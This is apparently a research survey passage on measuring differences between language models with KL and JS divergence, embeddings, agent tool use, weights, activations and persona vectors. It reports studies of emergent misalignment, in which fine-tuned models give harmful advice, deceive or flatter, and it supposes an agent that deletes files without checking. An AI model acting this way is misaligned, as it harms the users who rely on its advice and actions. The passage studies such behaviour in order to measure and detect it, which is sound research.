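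Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same base model as Shenfeld and colleagues and also trained it on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old abilities than their supervised model, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model in KL. This contradicts the simple claim that less KL means less forgetting, but it doesn't refute the original finding, because they measured KL on prompts that tested the old abilities, not on the new task, and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the base. They also studied only this one base model.

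For training runs on the same base model and task, KL is thus a reasonable early warning of forgetting, particularly when the differences in KL are large. It is a poor way to compare runs on different tasks. Forgetting is also a coarse measure of behaviour, because two models with equal accuracy can get different questions wrong.

### The likelihood of fixed answers

A cheaper test of behaviour is to compare how probable a model finds a good and a bad answer that a researcher has prepared in advance. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each prompt, they computed

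S = (average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer) − (the same average for the aligned answer).

The shift is S for the fine-tuned model minus S for the base. It is a difference between two average log-ratios on fixed texts, not a KL divergence, and a positive value means that fine-tuning favoured the misaligned answer. Separately, the three models wrote eight responses to each of 168 prompts outside their training subjects, and a language model judged them:

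| Training data | Mean shift, 50 prompts | Mean shift, 10 other prompts | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.448 | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 0.470 | 0.296 | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports | 0.412 | 0.290 | 27.3% |

On the ten other prompts, the three models' shifts differ by only about 2 percent, but the financial model gives misaligned responses over 25 percent more often than either of the others. On the first 50 prompts, the medical model has a larger shift than the sports model, but the sports model gives misaligned responses slightly more often. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and all the fixed answers came from the medical model, which may have inflated its shift.

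A more basic reason the shift can't be translated into a rate is that the rate of misaligned responses depends on the total probability of all misaligned answers, however worded, and two sample answers are little evidence of that total. If both answers have 100 tokens, a shift of 0.29 per token multiplies the odds between them by e²⁹, or about 4 trillion, but either text remains extremely improbable as an exact response.

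The shifts still contain some information about behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between token positions, with the base model's. On nine prompts, replacing five heads in each model lowered the rate of misaligned responses by 16 points in the medical model, 31 in the sports model and 38 in the financial model. Replacing only the three heads common to all three sets of five lowered S by 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12 respectively, which ranks the models in the same order. Fixed answers may therefore be more useful for following one intervention than for comparing finished models.

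### The same misalignment rate, different behaviour

A rate measured on generated responses can hide differences too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment with 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets, producing 104 models, and compared the results with the single rate most studies report, which is based on eight general questions.

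For each behaviour, the benchmark records how much of the possible increase took place:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The single rate correlated with the average shift at 0.84, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of models with identical single rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of each pair's largest difference was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items alone would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average single rate of zero, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18.

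Deception accounted for most of the largest disagreements, but the formula exaggerates these disagreements somewhat because the models were already deceptive in 46 to 70 percent of cases before fine-tuning. If the rate starts at 60 percent, a shift of 0.20 is a rise of only 8 percentage points, to 68 percent. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per data set, so the results don't show how much the profile would vary with the seed.

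The study compares behavioural measures with one another, but the same problem affects any single number, including a divergence from the base model. Suppose one fine-tuned model raises harmful advice from 1 to 27 percent and another raises flattery by the same amount. Both can be 0.67 nats from the base. If the two behaviours occur independently and nothing else has changed, the KL between the two fine-tuned models is 0.94 nats. Comparing them directly therefore detects a difference that can't be seen in their distances from the base, but it doesn't identify which model flatters and which gives harmful advice.

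A divergence could in turn help interpret some of the benchmark's results. Qwen3.8-27B hardly became more misaligned on any data set, although the training had converged. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture limited the effect of their fine-tuning method. Measuring KL on the benchmark's prompts would show whether the model's outputs had barely changed or had changed in ways the eight behaviours don't cover.

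### Comparing the meaning of responses

Suppose one model always advises "Keep taking the medicine" and another "Don't stop taking the medicine". Their JS divergence at the first token is 0.693 nats, the maximum, although the advice is the same. Response embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding model, or encoder, turns each response into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together.

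*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models from six families in this way, using the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. The distance between two models is the Euclidean distance between their vectors for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart, while GPT-2 was on average 88.5 from the other models. The method needs only text, so it works for models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

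The choice of encoder made little difference. With three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.92 to 0.93. For a variant that kept a separate vector for every token, it was 0.98. The ordering therefore doesn't depend on one encoder, but it may still miss differences that matter to users. An encoder might place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together, whereas next-token distributions can capture the difference at a single position.

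Random sampling also inflates the distances. Two copies of the same model will word their responses differently, so the distance between them is above zero even though their KL is zero. A correction like the one for training seeds works here, with repeated responses in place of repeated training runs. A researcher subtracts the average distance between two responses from the same model. If two models are 6.8 apart, and repeated responses are 6.0 apart for one and 5.6 for the other, the average to subtract is 5.8 and the corrected distance is 1.0.

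In theory, two models with a very small response-level KL must also have similar distributions of response vectors, because encoding the responses can't increase the divergence. If no two vectors are more than R apart, the models' average vectors for a prompt differ by at most R·√(KL/2). But models with similar vectors can still have a large KL, for instance because they use different words for the same answers.

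No study appears to have measured how closely embedding distances match distances between log-likelihood vectors for the same models and prompts. Both methods tend to place members of a model family near each other, which suggests some agreement. Oyama and colleagues prefer log-likelihoods partly because embedding distances depend on randomly generated text and on the choice of encoder. A direct test would need only open models and a shared set of prompts. It should report the correlation within families as well as overall, because a few outliers such as GPT-2 could produce a high overall correlation by themselves.

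### Comparing what agents do

Two models working as agents can describe their work in similar words while doing different things with their software tools. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model scored how similar each model's wording was to Claude's from 1 to 5, and a separate score measured how similar their tool use was.

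The tool score leaves out steps that every successful model takes. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent must call the cancellation tool, but looking up the booking first is optional. The score combines how often two models make the same optional choices with their habits of checking, retrying and reusing earlier results. Some examples show how far the two kinds of similarity can come apart:

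| Model | Similarity of wording (1 to 5) | Similarity of tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, with thinking | 3.65 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without thinking | 3.40 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.70 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.60 | 78.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro sounds much less like Claude than DeepSeek V3.1 does, but its tool use is closer to Claude's. The scores for sounding like Claude and for using tools like Claude have a correlation of 0.49 across the 16 models that aren't from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and 0.69 if the two other Claude models in the study are included. With so few models, the correlation of 0.49 is compatible with anything from no correlation to about 0.8.

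In a controlled test, Yang and colleagues trained a model to imitate a teacher. Its tool use became more like the teacher's and less like that of an unrelated model. But its similarity to both models rose on standard measures, so those measures probably reflected general improvement as well as imitation.

Per-token divergence can be tiny even when two agents pose very different risks, because the effects of single actions add up over a long task. Suppose one agent deletes a file without checking in 0.1 percent of its steps and another does so in 1 percent. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one unchecked deletion is 5 percent for the first agent and 39 percent for the second. The KL divergence for the whole task, with the riskier agent as the first argument, is 0.70 nats. If each step takes 200 tokens, this is 0.00007 nats per token, far less than the divergence from ordinary differences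 in wording.

The chain rule still applies to agents if both work in the same environment. Given the same history, a tool's results have the same probabilities whichever model called it, so these probabilities cancel in the log-ratio. The KL for the whole task is then the expected sum of the per-token KL over everything the first agent writes, including its tool calls. Measuring it requires letting the first agent act and computing both models' distributions at each token it writes. Recorded sessions from another model are a poor substitute because they may not include situations that the first agent's own actions create, such as a folder from which it has already deleted a file.

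## Does the divergence agree with distances between activations or weights?

Geometric measures compare two models by the distance between their weights, or between their internal activations on the same text. For very small changes in the weights, a simple formula relates this distance to the KL divergence. No such formula holds for larger changes, and the distance and the divergence can disagree badly.

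### Small changes in the weights

Let d be the vector of changes, with one entry for each weight. If the changes are small, then

KL ≈ ½ d′Fd = ½ Σ d_i F_ij d_j, with the sum over all pairs of weights i and j.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry F_ij is the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to weight i times the slope with respect to weight j, averaged over contexts and over tokens drawn from the model. So d′Fd is the average squared change in log-probability. KL has no term proportional to d because the probabilities must still add up to 1 after the change. Both directions of KL have the same approximation, and the approximation for JS is ⅛ d′Fd.

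Two steps of equal length in weight space can therefore change the outputs by very different amounts. Suppose F is 4 for one weight and 0.0004 for another. Changing only the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.02 nats, while changing only the second by the same amount gives 0.000002 nats.

The softmax function contributes to this inequality. In a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher information for the difference between their logits is p(1 − p). Raising that difference by 0.5 produces a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats if both tokens are equally likely. If one has a probability of one in a million, the same change produces about a ten-millionth of a nat.

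The formula fails when the change is large. Fine-tuning has to shift the logit difference by 11.6 to make the insult in the earlier two-token example appear one time in ten. With F computed at the base model, the formula gives a KL of 0.00007 nats, but the true KL is 0.105 nats in one direction and 1.06 in the other.

In a real model, behaviour is much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted the main directions in which training had moved the weights of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that give harmful advice. The curvature of a behavioural loss was about seven times as large along these directions as along random ones, so a step in a random direction would have to be about 2.6 times as long (the square root of seven) to raise the loss by the same amount.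 This result is for a single model, and Nadaf measured the curvature of a loss rather than of KL.

The problem also arises with activations. Researchers often add a vector to a model's activations and use a random vector of the same length as a control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that the random vector usually disturbs the outputs less than the added vector does, which makes the control too weak. The paper adjusts the random vector's length until both vectors produce the same average JS divergence.

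### Weights that drift while outputs stay put

Some large changes in the weights have no effect on the outputs. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and another neuron in the same layer has −2 and 4. Swapping the two neurons' weights moves the network a squared distance of 5² + 5² + 3² + 3² = 68 in weight space, but every output stays the same. In many networks, one can also gradually multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the outputs. d′Fd is zero along such a flat direction.

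*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* compares the two kinds of distance during training. For Pythia models between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the researchers fitted the squared distance from the starting point to a power of the number of steps since then. An exponent of 1 corresponds to a random walk. They did this for the weights and for the log-likelihood vectors, whose squared distance is proportional to the estimated KL:

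| Pythia model | Exponent, weights | Exponent, outputs | Growth over ten times as many steps, weights | Growth, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6× | 1.4× |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1× | 1.6× |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9× | 1.8× |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3× | 2.1× |

The weights thus keep drifting late in training, long after the outputs have nearly stopped changing. Using likelihoods instead of log-likelihoods changed the output exponents by at most 0.01, so the logarithm does not cause this difference.

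Kishino and colleagues attribute the gap to symmetries, such as swapping neurons, that let many settings of the weights give the same outputs. F has flat directions near these settings, so a path can go far in weight space but fold back on itself in output space. They call this explanation preliminary and have not tested it quantitatively.

Flat directions, in which the weights can change with little effect on predictions, might alone be enough to explain the result. Training reverses weight changes that harm predictions, so movement in sensitive directions soon stops growing, while movement in flat directions continues. This explanation doesn't require neurons to swap positions, which seems unlikely within 10,000 steps. To test it, one could split the weight changes between two checkpoints into sensitive and flat directions and see which part keeps growing.

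Weight distance also predicts forgetting poorly. In the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, KL(base, fine-tuned) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, while the sum of the absolute weight changes had an R² of only 0.34. Two other measures had an R² of 0.58: the spectral norm, which measures how strongly the change can stretch an input, and the squared changes weighted by Fisher information. The Fisher-weighted measure should track KL closely for small changes, so the weights may have changed too much for the approximation to hold, or the estimate of the Fisher information may have been too crude. Changes in activations were not a reliable predictor either, because their relation to forgetting differed between training methods.

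### Can two models agree in their outputs and differ inside?

Two models with exactly the same outputs have closely related representations, at least in the last layer. Let f(x) be the last activation vector for a context x, called the embedding, and g(v) the vector that the model stores for the token v, called the unembedding. The logit is their dot product:

ℓ(v) = f(x) · g(v).

Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(v) by the inverse transpose of A leaves the next-token distributions unchanged. Earlier work shows that, under the mild condition that the vectors span the whole space, if two models of this type have identical next-token distributions, one set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other.

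Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this need not hold, even approximately, when the distributions are only nearly identical. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two models with a smaller divergence whose embeddings are far from any linear relation.

The proof constructs such a pair, which six labels on a circle can illustrate. In the first model, the unembeddings have length ρ, with "cat" at 0 degrees, "dog" and "fox" 60 degrees to either side of it, "ship" and "truck" 120 degrees to either side, and "tree" at 180 degrees. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points towards its label. In the second model, "dog" swaps positions with "ship" and "fox" with "truck", and the pictures' embeddings move with their labels. No linear transformation takes one arrangement to the other.

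For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" the logit ρ. In the first model the runners-up are "dog" and "fox", with logits of ρ/2, and in the second they are "ship" and "truck". If ρ is 20, each runner-up has a probability of about 0.00005, and the KL is about 0.002 nats. If ρ is 40, the KL falls below a millionth of a nat, even though the embeddings have not changed. The models differ completely in what they treat as similar to a cat, but this difference affects only tokens that both models would almost never produce.

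Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind and increased ρ. They measured the similarity of the embeddings by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear transformation connects the two sets and 0 if they have no linear relation:

| Length of unembeddings (ρ) | KL, nats | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

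They also looked for the effect in image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot the clusters of images. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

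This experiment shows that ordinary training can rearrange clusters as in the proof. But the KL between these two runs was about 1.1 nats, which is large for a choice among ten classes, so the experiment doesn't show that models with a small KL differ internally. Two dimensions also leave little room, so some clusters must sit beside unrelated ones. When Nielsen and colleagues trained wider networks on artificial data, the representations were more similar across runs.

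The theorem limits what KL can guarantee for language models. Its main condition is common in text, since often only a few next tokens are plausible and tens of thousands have almost no probability. But two fine-tuned versions of one base model start with the same embeddings and unembeddings, and a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to rearrange them completely. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Earlier layers can differ even more, because later layers can undo their differences.

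### Distances that do give a guarantee

KL misses these differences because it weights each token by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance between distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance, in which a token with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as a common one. Roughly, it divides a token's log-probabilities under each model by how much they typically vary across inputs, then subtracts one model's values from the other's. The standard deviation of the difference across inputs measures how much the models disagree about that token. The distance is the largest such value for any token, or for any input in a similar comparison across tokens.

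If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. In the simulated pairs, the distance stayed near 1.32 while KL fell almost to zero, so it correctly reflected the difference between the representations. But the bound is a very weak guarantee for language models. With 4,096 dimensions, it rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.00012, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.

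Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, get a guarantee from a simpler quantity. They shift each model's logits so that they average zero in every context, then take the Euclidean distance between the two lists. A small logit distance ensures a high mean canonical correlation. It also ensures a small KL, because

2 KL ≤ (logit distance)², averaged over contexts.

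If two models share their unembeddings and have nearly the same last-layer activations, their logits are close and so are their outputs.

Going from KL back to logits is much harder. If no token's probability ever falls below τ, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 ln² τ / τ) · KL.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001, so the factor in front of KL is at least 53 million. Even with the smallest factor, a KL of 0.001 nats only limits the squared logit distance to 53,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The later paper also shows that using JS instead of KL would not help.

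Its experiments concern distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100 photographs, students trained to minimise KL reached a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with 0.76 for students trained to minimise the squared logit distance. The two groups had similar accuracies, at 48 and 49 percent. On artificial pictures of birds, a linear classifier could identify attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings, but it did little better than chance with the KL students' embeddings.

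These results support training on logits when the aim is to copy a teacher's representations. They are weaker evidence that models with equally small KL differ internally, because on two of the three data sets the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL. All the models were small classifiers.

### Measured correlations between activations and JS

The most direct test comes from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark for measures of representational similarity. They trained sets of classifiers that differed only in the random seed. For every pair, they computed the average JS divergence between the predicted class probabilities and the similarity of the last hidden layers, using 24 different measures. These are some of the rank correlations, where a higher value means better agreement with JS:

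| Measure of representational similarity | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs | GraphSAGE, a network of linked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Rank similarity | 0.56 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

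CKA and RSA both measure whether reviews that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Rank similarity compares the order of each review's nearest neighbours, and was the best of the 24 measures for BERT. The last measure is based on linear combinations of activations that are correlated between the models, and for BERT it ranked some of the pairs in the wrong order.

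Activations and outputs therefore agree moderately at best, and the level of agreement depends on the measure. Jaccard similarity, which counts shared nearest neighbours, agreed best with JS on average across the benchmark. But Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that Jaccard similarity's rank varied between 1 and 18 across models and data sets. A researcher who tries many measures and reports only the highest correlation will exaggerate the agreement.

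The benchmark's pairs are also unlike the ones that matter here. Models that differ only by seed have a narrow range of divergences, which usually lowers a correlation. The film-review task has only two classes, so each prediction is a single number. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still uses the same test to evaluate new similarity measures, so the test remains a standard, but it was designed for classifiers, not models that write text.

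### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A persona is usually represented geometrically by a persona vector, the average of a model's activations while it plays that character. Because all the personas belong to one model, their vectors share the same coordinates and can be compared without alignment.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted such vectors for 275 roles from three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. They used a language model to filter out responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses. They then looked for the directions along which the vectors varied most.

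Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as a consultant or a reviewer, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end. It ordered the roles very similarly in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. Moving activations along this axis away from the Assistant made the models take on other identities more readily, and extreme shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

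Persona vectors thus have a causal effect on the outputs, but distances between them need not match divergences. In ordinary conversations, the persona directions accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think that the rest probably carries content and syntax, which also determine the next token.

The vectors also mix two effects, because each persona was reading its own responses. The pirate's vector reflects both the model playing a pirate and the nautical words in the text so far. Computing the JS matrix on shared text removes the second effect. Nadaf removes it from the activations too, by generating a response under a neutral prompt and having the model read it twice, once with a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once with one that describes the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations then comes only from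 the description of the speaker.

Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found a set of persona directions common to all of them. A similar procedure with formal and casual speakers gave a set of style directions. The overlap between the two sets was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the persona directions lie outside the style directions. Comparing activations might therefore separate values from style, which an average divergence over tokens cannot do by itself.

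These directions also affect misalignment. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they may not be specific to broad misalignment.

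### One shift for all personas

Narrow fine-tuning appears to move all of a model's personas in much the same direction. When researchers extracted persona vectors before and after fine-tuning on harmful data, a single average shift accounted for most of the movement. A model that stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning also shifted this way, so the shift alone does not indicate misalignment. How far the Assistant moves compared with the other personas may be a better sign. Within each model family, misalignment was more frequent where the Assistant had moved further away from the other personas, but each family included only a handful of fine-tuned models.

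A shift shared by all persona vectors can change their cosine similarities, but it doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero and are 1.41 apart. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which are still 1.41 apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Subtracting the average over all personas from each vector before computing cosines removes this effect.

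JS changes too, and subtracting an average can't correct it. In the medicine example, the Assistant and the saboteur give "continue" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which puts them 0.368 nats apart. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "stop" by 5 for both. The Assistant now says "stop" with a probability of 0.943 and the saboteur with 0.999, and the JS falls to 0.018 nats, but the difference between their logits doesn't change. The personas would look merged in a JS matrix and unchanged in a matrix of distances between logits. Detecting that both now give bad advice requires comparing each persona with itself before fine-tuning.

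### Does distance from the training data predict misalignment?

Activations may also help predict where a fine-tuned model will misbehave. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's activations at the last token of 822 prompts from real conversations, then measured each one's cosine distance from the average activation for the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning the model, they had a language model score how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and score of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

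The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the noise. If all the groups held 20 prompts and the relation were linear, a correlation of this size across groups would correspond to about −0.2 across single prompts. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. For three of the four data sets (all but insecure code), open-ended prompts lay closer to the training data, and such prompts may simply give a model more room for an evil answer.

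*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. A model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variance in its alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

Researchers still dispute the role of personas in this. When Li and colleagues induced an evil persona with a prompt instead of fine-tuning, distance from the training data no longer predicted evil answers, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch of persona. In one model, they also found that the direction separating misaligned from aligned activations after training on insecure code was unrelated to the direction after training on medical advice (cosine −0.04). But Nadaf found that code shared the other subjects' common persona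 directions. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Nadaf extracted the directions from a model before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues extracted them from models after it.

Both prediction studies compare prompts within one model, not different models. Computing the KL between the original and the fine-tuned model on each of the 822 prompts would test whether their findings extend to the divergence. If KL also fell with distance from the training data, activations would predict where the outputs change, as well as where a judge finds them evil.

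### A direct test for personas

No published study appears to correlate a matrix of JS or KL divergences with a matrix of activation distances over the same personas or fine-tuned models. The closest result is G.'s correlation of 0.73 between activation distance and the log-likelihood ratio, but that correlation covers only the distances of 22 personas from the Assistant.

The missing test would be simple to run on an open model. A researcher would give every persona the same neutral responses and record the next-token distributions and activations at each position. Thirty personas would give 435 pairs to compare. The results would form a matrix of average JS divergences and, for each layer, a matrix of cosine distances between activations after subtracting their average over personas. The rank correlation between the JS matrix and each layer's cosine matrix would measure the agreement.

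Each persona appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the names of the personas in one matrix and recomputing the correlation thousands of times, then counting how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. The researcher should also choose the layer using one half of the personas and report the correlation for the other half.

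Noise limits how high the correlation can be. If the JS matrix has a reliability of 0.8, estimated from two halves of the prompts, and the activation matrix has a reliability of 0.9, even perfect agreement between the underlying distances would produce a correlation of only about 0.85 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.9). Without the two reliabilities, a correlation of 0.7 is hard to interpret.

In theory, cosine distance between activations should agree only imperfectly with the divergence, because it ignores how strongly the outputs respond to each direction of change in the activations. For a small difference h in a layer's activations, KL again has the form ½ h′Gh, where the matrix G describes that response. If cosine distance agreed poorly with JS but h′Gh agreed well, the poor agreement would be mainly because some activation differences hardly affect the next token.

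For fine-tuned versions of one base model, the same design could include a third matrix, containing the distances between the weight changes. In every case, the researcher should repeat the analysis for personas at a similar distance from the Assistant. A high correlation over all pairs might only mean that both matrices separate a consultant from a ghost. They could still disagree on how much a consultant differs from a saboteur.
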